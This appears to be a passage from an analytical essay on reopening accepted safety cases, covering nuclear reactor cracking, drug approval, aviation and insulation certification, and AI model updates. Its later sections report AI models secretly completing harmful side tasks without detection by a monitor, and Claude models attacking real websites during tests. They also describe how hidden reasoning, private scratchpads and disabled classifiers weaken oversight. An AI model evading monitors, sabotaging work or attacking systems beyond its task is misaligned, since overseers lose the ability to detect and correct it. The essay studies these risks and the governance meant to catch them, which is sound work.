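The regulator accepted the new case mainly because the number of cracked bricks is a poor measure of danger. A brick with a single crack no wider than 6 millimetres behaves almost like an intact one. Wider cracks and bricks in several pieces bend the channels more, and EDF expected few of them. It forecast 49 bricks with two or more full cracks, for example, while its analysis found that the core could tolerate 300. Even if a severe earthquake added 100, the total would be about half the tolerable number.

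ONR also had better evidence than in 2018. EDF had added the missing kind of cracking to its model. After further months of operation, inspections of Reactor 4 and the two similar reactors at Hinkley Point B had matched the new forecasts. ONR made EDF update its figures with the latest inspection results, and ONR's own advisers got similar answers. The permission ran out after about six months, when EDF would have to inspect the core again and submit another case.

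### Reopened properly or moved to fit

EDF's critics thought the limit had been raised simply to accommodate the cracks. Ian Fairlie of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament told The Ferret that ONR was "continuously moving the safety goalposts". EDF replied that its opponents did not understand how safety cases develop with new evidence. ONR said that everyone involved had always expected the tolerance level to rise as methods of analysis improved.

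There is good evidence that EDF and the regulator, ONR, reopened the case properly. The reactor stood idle for almost two and a half years, and ONR could have refused to let it restart. EDF's engineers found that they had not properly modelled how the building would rock in an earthquake, and that some of the keys holding the bricks together might be up to 45 per cent weaker than they had assumed. A company that only wanted a higher number would have had little reason to look for such problems. ONR was not satisfied with EDF's original submission and asked for more evidence about cracking during an earthquake before it agreed.

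The regulator describes the old allowance of 350 as an "arbitrary" level of cracking that EDF undertook not to pass before the next inspection. It was never the point at which the reactor became dangerous. If that description is right, the allowance worked as a trigger for re-examination, and raising it afterwards was reasonable.

However, the history of the limits supports the critics. In January 2017, more than a year before the inspection, The Herald reported that EDF was asking to raise the permitted share of cracked bricks from 10 to 20 per cent. Each later case set the tolerance level at a similar multiple of what EDF needed. The last of these cases, covered in ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7799* (2021), renamed the limit and raised it to 1,900.

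| Safety case | Cracked bricks EDF wanted to allow or expected | Tolerance level | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in March 2018 | 350 (allowance) | 700 | 2.0 |
| Reactor 4, August 2019 | 700 (allowance) | 1,331 | 1.9 |
| Reactor 3, August 2020 | 781 (forecast) | 1,331 | 1.7 |
| Both reactors, April 2021 | 947 (higher of two forecasts) | 1,900 | 2.0 |

The pattern does not prove the analysis was wrong. EDF could legitimately choose a number that left a comfortable margin and then test whether the core would tolerate it, as long as the test could fail. In 2020, the regulator's graphite specialist thought 1,331 was about as far as the analysis could go, and that EDF's method was approaching "its limit of viability" unless it gave up some of its cautious assumptions. The 2021 case gave one up by counting friction between the bricks, which EDF had deliberately left out before. Including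 friction made the model more accurate, but it also used up some of the margin that had made earlier errors tolerable.

On balance, the closure from 2018 to 2020 looks like a proper reopening. The later increases in the limit are harder to judge, because EDF knew what limit it needed before it did the analysis. It would have helped if EDF and the regulator had written down in 2018 what evidence would justify a higher limit, as well as the limit itself. EDF closed the station for good in January 2022, 15 months earlier than it had once planned.

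The same argument has since arisen at Torness, another Scottish station. The Ferret's *Alarm over bid to keep cracked reactors running by cutting nuclear safety* reports that the estimate for one reactor there rose from 585 cracked bricks in March 2025 to 782 in August. EDF wants to relax the tolerance limit, but the regulator has disputed this, and its expert panel has noted a "trend of under-predicting cracking". That disagreement is some evidence that the regulator does not approve every increase.

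At Hunterston, nobody could count the cracks while the reactor was running, so EDF relied on a model to predict when the number would reach the limit of 350. The model was wrong, and inspectors found that the reactor had already passed the limit. A limit on something that people can only estimate needs frequent measurements, or a margin wide enough to cover errors in the model.

### Safety indicators for automated vehicles

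UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, was first published in 2020 and applies the same idea to self-driving cars. It asks companies to attach safety performance indicators to their safety cases. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false or in serious doubt, and the company should find out why, even if nobody has been hurt.

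Suppose a safety case claims that a car will pass within a metre of a pedestrian at speed no more than once in a million kilometres. After 2 million kilometres, the fleet has recorded nine such passes. If the claim were true, the expected number would be two at most, and the chance of nine or more would be about 1 in 4,000. The company has already said what rate would contradict the claim, so it does not have to decide whether a near miss was a one-off or whose fault it was.

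An indicator of this kind might have helped with the 737 MAX. Boeing claimed that pilots would react within four seconds, but in 2012 a test pilot took more than ten. If the claim had come with a duty to measure reaction times in simulators, that result would have been recorded as a breach.

The company usually chooses both the measurements and the thresholds, which is the weak point of this approach. It can pick things that are easy to measure and thresholds it is sure to meet, and it will have no indicator for an assumption it never wrote down. UL 4600 does not set the numbers, and a company that follows it voluntarily can respond to a breach by changing the threshold. At Hunterston, EDF at least needed the regulator's agreement to do that.

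### Makena and conditional approval

When a regulator approves something, it can also say that the evidence is incomplete and that a later study will settle the matter. This should make a reversal less embarrassing, because nobody claimed to be certain. It should also put the burden of argument back on the company, which has promised to supply the missing evidence.

The FDA's accelerated approval is meant to keep a case open after a drug is approved. The FDA can approve a drug for a serious condition based on an indirect measure of benefit, but the company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. In February 2011, the FDA approved Makena this way, as an injection to prevent premature birth in women who had already had a premature baby. In a trial of 463 women published in 2003, 37 per cent of women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 per cent on a placebo.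 The second trial had to test whether the babies were healthier.

That trial, PROLONG, enrolled about 1,700 women and reported its results in March 2019. About 11 per cent of the women on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 per cent of those on the placebo, and their babies were no healthier. Even so, the drug kept its approval until April 2023.

Waiting for the PROLONG trial took up two-thirds of the 12 years between approval and withdrawal. Once Makena was on sale and doctors were recommending it, few American women wanted to risk getting a placebo, so the researchers recruited mostly abroad. This later gave the company an argument for keeping the drug on the market, because the women in PROLONG were at much lower risk of preterm birth than those in the earlier trial, in which 31 per cent of the placebo group had given birth before 35 weeks. The company said the drug might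 work only in women at higher risk. The objection was reasonable, but the American women in PROLONG showed no clear benefit either, and the trial had been meant to prove that the drug worked.

In October 2019, after the results, the FDA's outside advisers voted only nine to seven for withdrawal. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later. The company used its right to a hearing, which did not take place until October 2022. The advisers then voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal, and the FDA made its final decision six months later. The agency took 19 months from the results to propose the withdrawal and another 30 to complete it, while the company could go on selling the drug.

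This delay arose largely because Makena's approval stayed in force until somebody ended it. The company gained from every month of argument, and the FDA had to do most of the work. Concern for reputation explains little of the delay, since the office that had approved the drug was also the one trying to withdraw it.

In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirming trial be under way before it approves the drug, which makes recruitment easier. The FDA must set conditions for the trial by the date of approval, and the company must report on the trial's progress every six months. Congress also replaced the hearing with a shorter procedure, in which the company can meet the head of the agency or a delegate and appeal in writing. These changes address both of the main delays, but they do not make an approval expire when a trial fails. In the European Union, a conditional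 approval lasts one year, and the company must apply to renew it.

### What outside reviewers need

Reviewers who took no part in accepting a safety case have no earlier judgement to defend. Whether this makes a difference depends on who chooses and pays them, what they can see, and what happens if they disagree.

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment that changed this for some factories. Their auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a common fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. This suggests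 that an auditor's honesty depends heavily on who pays, though the experiment cannot show which of the changes mattered most, and a smoke reading is much easier to recheck than a safety argument.

Access for reviewers includes examining the analysis behind a safety case as well as reading the finished document. At Hunterston, ONR asked a panel of independent graphite experts to examine how EDF predicted the worst kinds of cracking. ONR reports that EDF had assigned zero probability to a brick breaking straight into three or more pieces. The panel knew of a channel that had no cracked bricks in 2017 but, a year later, had one with two full cracks and three partial ones, and it advised that EDF could not rule out such a break. Statisticians from a government laboratory separately warned that EDF's "99.9 per cent" figure might not cover all the uncertainty about such bricks.

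EDF reran its forecasts with more pessimistic assumptions, including a worst case. The results still fell within the proposed allowance, so the reviewers changed the analysis but not the decision. At Torness, the regulator questioned EDF's measurements of crack width, which led the company to admit "a number of errors and incorrect assumptions", according to The Ferret. These examples show that outside reviewers with the detailed data can find mistakes the company has overlooked, but they cannot show how often such reviewers miss something.

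Even good access helps less when few people understand the technology. The graphite specialist who assessed Reactor 4 noted that no comparable model of a whole core existed outside EDF. Engineers had checked EDF's model mainly against test rigs, none of which included bricks in three or more pieces. The regulator's advisers could challenge the inputs and make their own forecasts of cracking, but they relied heavily on EDF's model to predict how the cracks would affect the channels. Reviewers also need enough time to read what they receive, and a duty to do so, as QinetiQ showed when it approved the Nimrod reports without reading them.

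Finally, someone needs the power to act on the reviewers' doubts. The graphite panel could only advise, but it advised a regulator that could keep the reactor shut. The FDA's drug safety staff had the expertise and much of the data on Vioxx, but the decision belonged to the office that had approved the drug. Reviewers without such power, including most outside reviewers of AI developers' risk reports, can publish their disagreement, which helps only if the company or its regulator fears the publicity. Even a power short of a veto, such as the right to pause the process until the company answers in writing, would give the company a reason to respond.

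### Acting without an admission of error

The four arrangements differ in what starts a re-examination and in what happens to the permission if nobody then makes a decision.

| Arrangement | What starts the re-examination | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|
| Review at a fixed date | The calendar | Operation usually continues |
| Limit written in advance | A measurement | Operation stops if the limit is binding |
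| Conditional approval | The result of a study | The approval continues unless it has an expiry date |
| Outside reviewer | The reviewer's judgement | It depends on the reviewer's power |

A fixed date starts a review without anyone admitting an error, but somebody still has to conclude that the old case was wrong, and a team can simply copy the old case instead. An outside reviewer can reach that conclusion without embarrassment. The people who accepted the case may still feel judged, and they have reason to resist unless the reviewer can overrule them.

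Conditional approval should remove most of the embarrassment of reversing a decision, since the regulator has said from the start that it might be wrong. But a company can still profit from delay. The FDA was willing to change its mind about Makena, yet the drug stayed on sale for another four years because the company had money to lose and the approval had no end date.

A binding limit comes closest to working automatically. To keep Reactor 3 shut, EDF only had to count the cracks, without first admitting that its old safety case was bad. It could then describe the missing mechanism as something it had learned. But people can also raise a limit without admitting that the old case was bad. The later permissions at Hunterston guarded against this because each expired after a few months of operation. If EDF and the regulator had failed to agree on a new limit, the reactors would have stayed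 off.

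## Changed products and updated AI models: what an old acceptance still covers

Many manufacturers change a product after acceptance and keep selling it under the old approval, and an AI developer may change a model several times a year. The old evidence may be sound, but it describes an earlier version. This problem did not arise at Hunterston, where EDF and its regulator argued for years about the same graphite bricks, so nobody doubted which reactors the safety cases described.

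### The aviation rule on changed products

Until the early 1940s, an American manufacturer that put a different engine into an approved aircraft had to apply for a new type certificate and meet the latest standards. According to the FAA, this was a reasonable burden because the standards changed slowly. Later rules let manufacturers amend an existing certificate instead, and small changes added up to large differences from the original aircraft. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) cites this accumulation as a reason for the stricter rule the agency adopted in 2000.

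That rule, section 21.101 (*Designation of applicable regulations* in the eCFR), requires a company that changes an approved aircraft to show that the change, and every area it affects, meets the standards in force when the company applies for approval. A maker that replaces the cabin wiring has to re-examine whatever depends on the wiring, but it can still rely on old tests of the wings. A company can also use older standards if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, or that the newer standard would be impractical or add little to safety.

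A change automatically counts as significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The FAA must also consider each change together with earlier ones, so a company gains little by splitting a big redesign into small steps. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate nearly everything again, the eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* says the company must apply for a new certificate.

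This only works if somebody notices which assumptions a change affects. On the 737 MAX, the FAA still assumed that pilots would cope with a runaway stabiliser as before, even though MCAS had removed the most natural way of stopping one.

### A fire test for a different board

British builders had much weaker protection when they bought K15, a foam insulation board made by Kingspan. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) reports that a wall containing K15 passed a large-scale fire test called BS 8414 in May 2005. The test assesses a complete wall, so the result applied only to that combination of materials on a masonry backing. But Kingspan advertised K15 itself as suitable for buildings over 18 metres high.

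In 2006, Kingspan changed the foam's chemistry and manufacturing process and began to perforate its foil facing. The foil's manufacturer had warned in 2005 that perforations could let gases from the foam escape and burn. Kingspan kept the name K15 and went on citing the 2005 test. Its internal procedure for approving product changes included fire testing, but the company started selling the new board before the tests were finished. Philip Heath, the manager responsible, signed off the fire section in February 2008. He told the inquiry that a signature meant only that the work was in hand.

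By then Kingspan had evidence that the change mattered. On 20 December 2007, a wall containing the new K15 failed the large-scale test so badly that the laboratory ended the test early for fear of the building catching fire. Ivor Meredith, who worked on Kingspan's fire testing, called it a "raging inferno" and told his managers that the new board behaved very differently from the old one. Three more walls failed by June 2008. In a smaller test that April, the new foam ignited faster than the old foam and gave off about twice as much heat.

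In October 2008, the British Board of Agrément, a commercial certification body, issued a certificate for K15 that cited the 2005 test. Kingspan had not told the certifier that the board had changed or that four walls had failed, although their contract required it to. The next year, Heath stopped large-scale testing of K15 and decided to rely on a certificate from another body "until we are challenged". No wall with the new K15 was classified as meeting the fire criteria until June 2015, and the 2005 test report stayed in circulation until October 2020.

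Kingspan (2020) admitted "important process shortcomings" in its handling of fire tests. Kingspan (2021) said that K15 made up only about 5 per cent of the insulation bought for Grenfell Tower, and that the builders had used it without Kingspan's knowledge. The inquiry agrees that the tower's cladding panels were the main reason the fire spread so fast. Kingspan (2021) also argued that new tests supported its earlier claims. But a pass in 2015 or later does not show what Kingspan knew in 2008, and each new pass covers only the wall tested.

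The 2005 result was never shown to be wrong, but it applied to a board that Kingspan no longer made. Before December 2007, Kingspan was selling a new product under an acceptance that didn't cover it. From then on, it also had strong evidence against the product and hid that evidence from the certifier, so this was concealment as well as lock-in. The FAA knows when a manufacturer wants to change an aircraft because the manufacturer has to apply, but Kingspan's customers and certifiers didn't know that the board had changed.

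### What changes in an AI model

AI developers also usually decide for themselves whether a change needs a new assessment. Keeping track of changes to a model involves more than keeping track of changes to a foam recipe, because a model's behaviour depends partly on how people set it up and use it.

| What changes | Example | Evidence that may no longer apply |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Further training on new data | Tests of the model's goals and abilities |
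| System prompt, the developer's standing instructions | Telling the model to finish tasks without asking permission | Tests of behaviour under the old instructions |
| Tools | Access to email or a company's servers | Claims that the model lacks the means to do harm |
| Safeguards | A weaker monitor, or fewer human checks | Claims that somebody would notice misbehaviour |
| Scale of use | Ten million tasks a day in place of a thousand | Claims that a rare failure is unlikely to occur |

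The last row is arithmetic. A failure that occurs once in a million tasks will happen about once every three years at a thousand tasks a day, and about ten times a day at ten million tasks a day.

Changing a model's set-up can greatly change its test results even when the weights stay the same. Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4 describes a test called SHADE-Arena, in which the model has to complete an ordinary task and a secret harmful one while another model watches for anything suspicious. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing and the monitor could read the reasoning, it never completed the harmful task undetected, because it kept mentioning that task. With written reasoning switched off, it succeeded in 17 per cent of attempts. With a private scratchpad that the monitor could not see, it succeeded in 26 per cent. A safety case that cites one of these figures applies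 only to the set-up that produced it.

### How Anthropic extended a conclusion to later models

Anthropic's pilot report is about sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own, such as corrupting safety research, that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk from Opus 4 to be very low but not negligible. It based this judgment on the model's limited abilities and similarity to earlier models, the lack of any sign that the model had consistent dangerous goals, and the company's monitoring and security.

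Anthropic expected to release similar models soon, so it listed the 13 claims its conclusion depended on and gave an example of what would undermine each. A new model needs its own alignment audit, a set of tests for dangerous goals and behaviour, unless it is a small patch that uses less than 5 per cent of the original fine-tuning computation and that Anthropic does not expect to affect the model's alignment. The conclusion is also in doubt if a new model's reasoning improves by as much as three months of progress at the early-2025 pace, or if fewer than 25 technical staff can see what a model is doing in a risky setting. Events outside Anthropic can also cast doubt on it, such as a credible report that a major government where Claude is in use relies heavily on AI for high-stakes decisions.

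Like the aviation rule, this test checks whether named assumptions still hold. The important difference is that Anthropic applies the test to itself.

Anthropic left out most of the evidence from Opus 4's use after release because it wanted an argument that it could readily apply to later models. A new model has no service record, so an argument based on Opus 4's record would not apply to it. But this excludes some of the best evidence about Opus 4. The report would understate the case for the model if it had behaved well for months, and might miss the problem if it had behaved badly. Anthropic still drew on its experience with an earlier model, Sonnet 3.7, which had behaved much the same in use as in testing. Also, under one of the 13 conditions, a seriously harmful act by a model that had passed an audit would cast doubt on the audit.

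Anthropic then checked Opus 4.1, a modest update, against the whole list. For six claims, it wrote only that the new release changed nothing. For others, it relied on a lighter audit, which found no major new concerns. It concluded that the report covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, because Sonnet 4.5 was more capable and both models were more likely to recognise when they were being tested. Anthropic had released all three models before it finalised the report on 26 October 2025, so the finished report did not cover two of its newest models.

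METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that Opus 4.1 was within scope and that the risk would be low for any other model that met the conditions. METR based this agreement partly on details of how the two models differed. Anthropic had removed those details from the public version, so outsiders cannot check that step.

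METR's main doubts were about the original evidence. It thought Opus 4 might recognise a test, or reason about a harmful goal, without writing anything down, so the alignment audit might be less reliable than Anthropic believed. METR still considered the risk low, mainly because Opus 4's abilities were limited. But if an audit cannot detect a certain kind of bad behaviour in Opus 4, a similar result from the same audit of a later model such as Opus 4.1 adds little reassurance. METR also wanted Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, so that readers could tell what would change the conclusion.

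### Tracing one change through the evidence

Suppose model A has the same test results as Opus 4, and its developer claims it cannot carry out complex sabotage without anyone noticing. Model B is identical except that it does most of its reasoning in a form people cannot read. The developer can go through the evidence item by item, much as Kelly and McDermid recommend for a change to a safety case.

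| Evidence about model A | Does it still support the claim for model B? |
|---|---|
| It never evaded the monitor when its written reasoning was visible | No, because the monitor has much less to read |
| It evaded the monitor in 26 per cent of attempts with a private scratchpad | It is the closest result available, but it counts against the claim |
| An alignment audit found no consistent dangerous goals | Doubtful, because hidden reasoning could also hide a goal |
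| It often makes mistakes on tasks that take more than tens of minutes | Only if the new way of reasoning has not made B more reliable |
| People review important code, and security systems watch the servers | Yes, because they respond to what the model does |

The most reassuring number, zero, is therefore no use for model B. At a 26 per cent success rate, a model that made five independent attempts would have a 78 per cent chance of getting away with at least one, unless somebody caught an earlier attempt and stopped the model. Anthropic considered the scratchpad version of the test artificially easy, so 26 per cent may be too high. It could also be too low, because it is hard in practice to change only one property of a model, and a new way of reasoning may well make B more capable.

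Model B might still be safe enough to use, but its developer would have to defend it mainly with code review and security, which played a supporting role in the argument for A. Anthropic expected that most changes of this sort would require its report to be fully revised and approved again, if the new model performed about as well as Opus 4 or better. If B instead reasoned just as A did but had a new tool that gave it access to the company's servers, the test results about visible reasoning would still apply, but the developer would have to reassess security.

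### Inheriting an answer or dropping the question

Conditions like Anthropic's can let a conclusion stand even when the models have changed greatly since the evidence was gathered. One condition puts the conclusion in doubt if a model has at least five times as much of a certain kind of training as the last model the report covered. Three successive fourfold increases would each stay below that threshold, though together they would multiply the training by 64. Another condition would probably be triggered in that case, because it measures improvements in reasoning against Opus 4 itself. The FAA addresses the problem more directly by considering all the relevant earlier changes together.

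Anthropic soon moved away from extending old reports. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it had committed to writing a new sabotage report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, partly to avoid difficult judgements about whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers all the company's models, including those it runs only internally, though most of the analysis is about Opus 4.6. Anthropic plans to publish such a report every three to six months.

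Frequent new reports make it less likely that an outdated conclusion will be applied to an updated model, but they also make it easier to move on to the next report before anyone has established whether the argument in the last one was sound.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how this can happen. That section of the February report assessed the risk that Opus 4.6 could automate research and development, which might speed up technical progress dangerously. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. According to the review, the key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Someone who put the chance at 1 per cent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 49 per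 cent.

Five of the 16 people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it worried that people might feel pushed towards a reassuring answer when only those who gave worrying ones were contacted again. It also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it, for instance if people chose the direction and the model did everything else.

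METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found the argument for that conclusion inadequate. It concluded that it would probably have disagreed from the report alone. It was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a field of research.

METR began its formal review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of objections on 25 March, and delivered its two final versions on 27 April. By the time METR published them in May, Anthropic had announced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of that model, estimates from benchmark scores that the length of task a model could complete with a 50% success rate had risen from about 12 hours of human work to 87. METR notes that neither the report nor its own review applies to Mythos Preview. The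 most reassuring evidence came from months of public use of Opus 4.6 and could not simply be assumed to hold for the new model.

Replacement by a newer model did not clearly prevent a reopening in this case. METR finished its work, published the version that criticised the original report, and expected Anthropic to correct the survey result. The review's result still mattered because Opus 4.6 remained in public use, while Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. But if a careful review takes about two months and a much stronger model can appear in that time, reviewers will often be judging a model that is no longer the most dangerous.

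It can be reasonable to drop an old question. Suppose the company with the faulty valve were about to retire its machines, so that only a twentieth of the 200 million loss could still be avoided. Reopening the case would then cost 20 million to save at most 10 million. But if the new machines used the same valve, the loss would carry over to them. Similarly, a developer can reuse a badly designed survey for its next model. When the next case relies on the same method, the old question is still worth settling, even if nobody uses the old model.

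A developer may also find it more comfortable to replace a safety case than to reopen it. Reopening the case for Opus 4.6 might mean admitting a mistake, whereas a report on its successor can use better methods without explaining why the old ones were inadequate. One remedy is to require the developer to discuss the old report when it releases the new model. *RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, says the company's policy now requires this when a new model is significantly more capable. Such a discussion could still leave out whether the old argument was sound at the time.

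### Dynamic safety cases

Some researchers want to update a single safety case automatically rather than write a new one for each release. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed these "dynamic safety cases" in 2015, and Cârlan and colleagues adapted the idea in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They propose software that helps developers write and revise a safety case, with people still making the decisions. It combines the safety performance indicators recommended by UL 4600, the standard for automated vehicles, with safety arguments that a computer can check for consistency. They demonstrate it on a template for the claim that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities.

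Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot break into a well-defended network, and bases this on a test in which the model succeeds in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. The developer records the claim, the test and the 5 per cent limit in the software. A few months later, somebody gives the model better tools and the success rate rises to 12 per cent. The software marks the claim as unsupported, along with every conclusion that depends on it, and alerts the person responsible. That person might restrict the tools, add a safeguard or withdraw the model.

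This would help most with the tedious part of Kelly and McDermid's procedure, finding everything that a change affects. It would also make a change in tools or prompts harder to overlook, as long as somebody reran the test. But the software can only check what people have put into it. If the developer never recorded the assumption that the model cannot recognise a test, the software will not raise an alert when that assumption fails. Cârlan and colleagues accept that the original argument still has to be right, especially for the most severe risks.

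Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to begin earlier, during development, and to cover decisions about training, such as whether to adopt a design whose reasoning people cannot easily follow. They criticise proposals that split the argument into parts, such as a safety case for the first stage of training alone, because choices at one stage affect the risks at the next. Under their approach, the developer of model B would have had to justify the model's hidden reasoning before building it.

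They also warn about "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision already made. Automation could make this worse, because a document that updates itself every night looks current even if nobody has thought about its argument for a year.

### What the law requires developers to update

Three sets of rules now address updates directly. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it can help developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended in 2026 to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

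| Event | EU code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a new model | New risk report to the EU's AI Office | Public report on the model | Public report on the model |
| Change to an existing model | Update if the change materially undermines the case for accepting the risk | New public report if the developer "substantially" modifies the model | As in California |
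| New evidence about an unchanged model | Update if it materially undermines that case | No specific duty to update the report | No specific duty to update the report |
| Passage of time | Update at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Yearly review of the company's safety framework | Yearly review of the company's safety framework |
| Serious incident | May require an update, besides a separate duty to report it | Report to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report to the state, generally within 72 hours |

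The EU code comes closest to requiring developers to reopen a safety case. A signatory must update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risk. The code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, a material change in how people use the model, evidence that the original tests were misleading, and a serious incident or near miss, even one involving a similar model. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also describe in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail, much as Anthropic did in its pilot report.

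In California, the main trigger is a release. A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, and large developers must include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not define a substantial modification but requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide. Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework serves this purpose. Because each company sets its own test, one might have to report a change that another would not. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

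If researchers found a serious flaw in the tests of an unchanged model, SB 53 would not specifically require the model's developer to correct the published report. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might discourage a developer from repeating the old conclusion. But the law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, even if they later turn out to be wrong.

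The EU code also lets a signatory skip the six-monthly update if it will release a more capable model within a month. This saves work on a report that will soon be outdated, and the signatory still has a separate duty to respond to evidence that undermines the old justification. But the developer is usually the first to judge whether the evidence does undermine it, and it will have to do so while most of its safety staff are busy with the new model.

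## New evidence after an AI model is released: when published risk conclusions were revised

In August 2026, Anthropic publicly raised a risk rating from its February risk report. The rating covered the risk that individuals or small groups with limited resources would use a model to obtain a known chemical or biological weapon. In February, Anthropic had called this risk "very low but not negligible". In August it concluded that the risk in February had been low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The rating rose by only one level, but to change it Anthropic had to say that its February argument had left something out.

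### Biological filters that were off for eleven months

Anthropic protects its stronger models with classifiers, programs that scan conversations in real time and block those that could help someone build a biological weapon. In February the company listed a second protection, the manual vetting of any user it exempted from the classifiers.

Neither protection covered the platforms on which contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. The classifiers did not run on any of that traffic from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors had no screening that could have stopped even a poorly resourced attacker.

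The Next Web reports that a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Reviewers therefore received no flagged conversations, and anyone looking for them later had to go back to the raw transcripts. Some people on these platforms were paid to attack the model, so a record with no blocked requests should have looked odd to anyone monitoring it. Anthropic now writes that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

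To find out what had happened, Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to review every message people had sent in those eleven months. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | No reading reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming, in which testers attack the model | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
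| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found only a handful of conversations whose content had both harmless and harmful uses, and no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The search is reassuring about the 62 but less so about the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. The attacker's questions would have looked like ordinary red-teaming work. If staff read 30 of 378 transcripts and find nothing wrong, up to about 34 of the 378 could still be misuse, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A few people could have read the other 348 in a few days. The result also depends on how often Sonnet 5 recognises a dangerous conversation.

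Anthropic raised the rating even though the gap probably did no harm, because the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This is sound reasoning. Suppose a careful company overlooks a failure like this once in ten years and a careless one does so once a year, and that assessors had thought there was a 10 per cent chance the company was careless. One such failure in eleven months should raise that to about 33 per cent, whether or not anyone exploited it.

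In April 2026, Anthropic learned of a second failure on the same platforms. An outsider reported that a few contractors had used a flaw to obtain an access key and were running models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable, with no biological classifiers blocking its answers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

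Until somebody found that the classifiers were missing, the rating went uncorrected because nobody had noticed the problem, not because of lock-in. Anthropic restored the classifiers in April and changed the published rating in August. It was right to restore the classifiers first, since that removed most of the danger and correcting a document would not have reduced it. But for those four months, the February report still gave readers a rating based on a false premise.

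In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, according to PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). The cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) run from December 2025 to August 2026. They confirm that people attempt such misuse and that Anthropic catches some of them, but they don't show what share it catches. For most of that period, nobody was catching any misuse on the contractor platforms.

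### A higher rating for misalignment

Anthropic also raised its rating from very low to low for misalignment in high-stakes settings, the danger that a model will misuse its access to important systems without being told to. The company cited recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, but added that its arguments "likely still support" the older rating.

After a serious failure in OpenAI's testing, Anthropic reviewed its own past test runs and found three in which a Claude model had attacked real websites, Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, puts the number of runs reviewed at 141,006 and asks whether Anthropic can now affirm that there were no other incidents. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has since extended its monitoring to most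 internal use of its frontier models as agents. Because the incidents happened on outsiders' systems, it has also asked outside organisations that test unreleased models with weaker cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices.

Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies closely, agrees with the new rating but thinks Anthropic's argument never supported the old one. One of the argument's eight claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. The overall risk must be at least as high as that risk, so it could not have been very low unless the company was using "low" in two senses. He also objects to the claim that Anthropic would notice if its models were misbehaving badly, since it did not notice the three incidents until trouble at another company prompted it to look.

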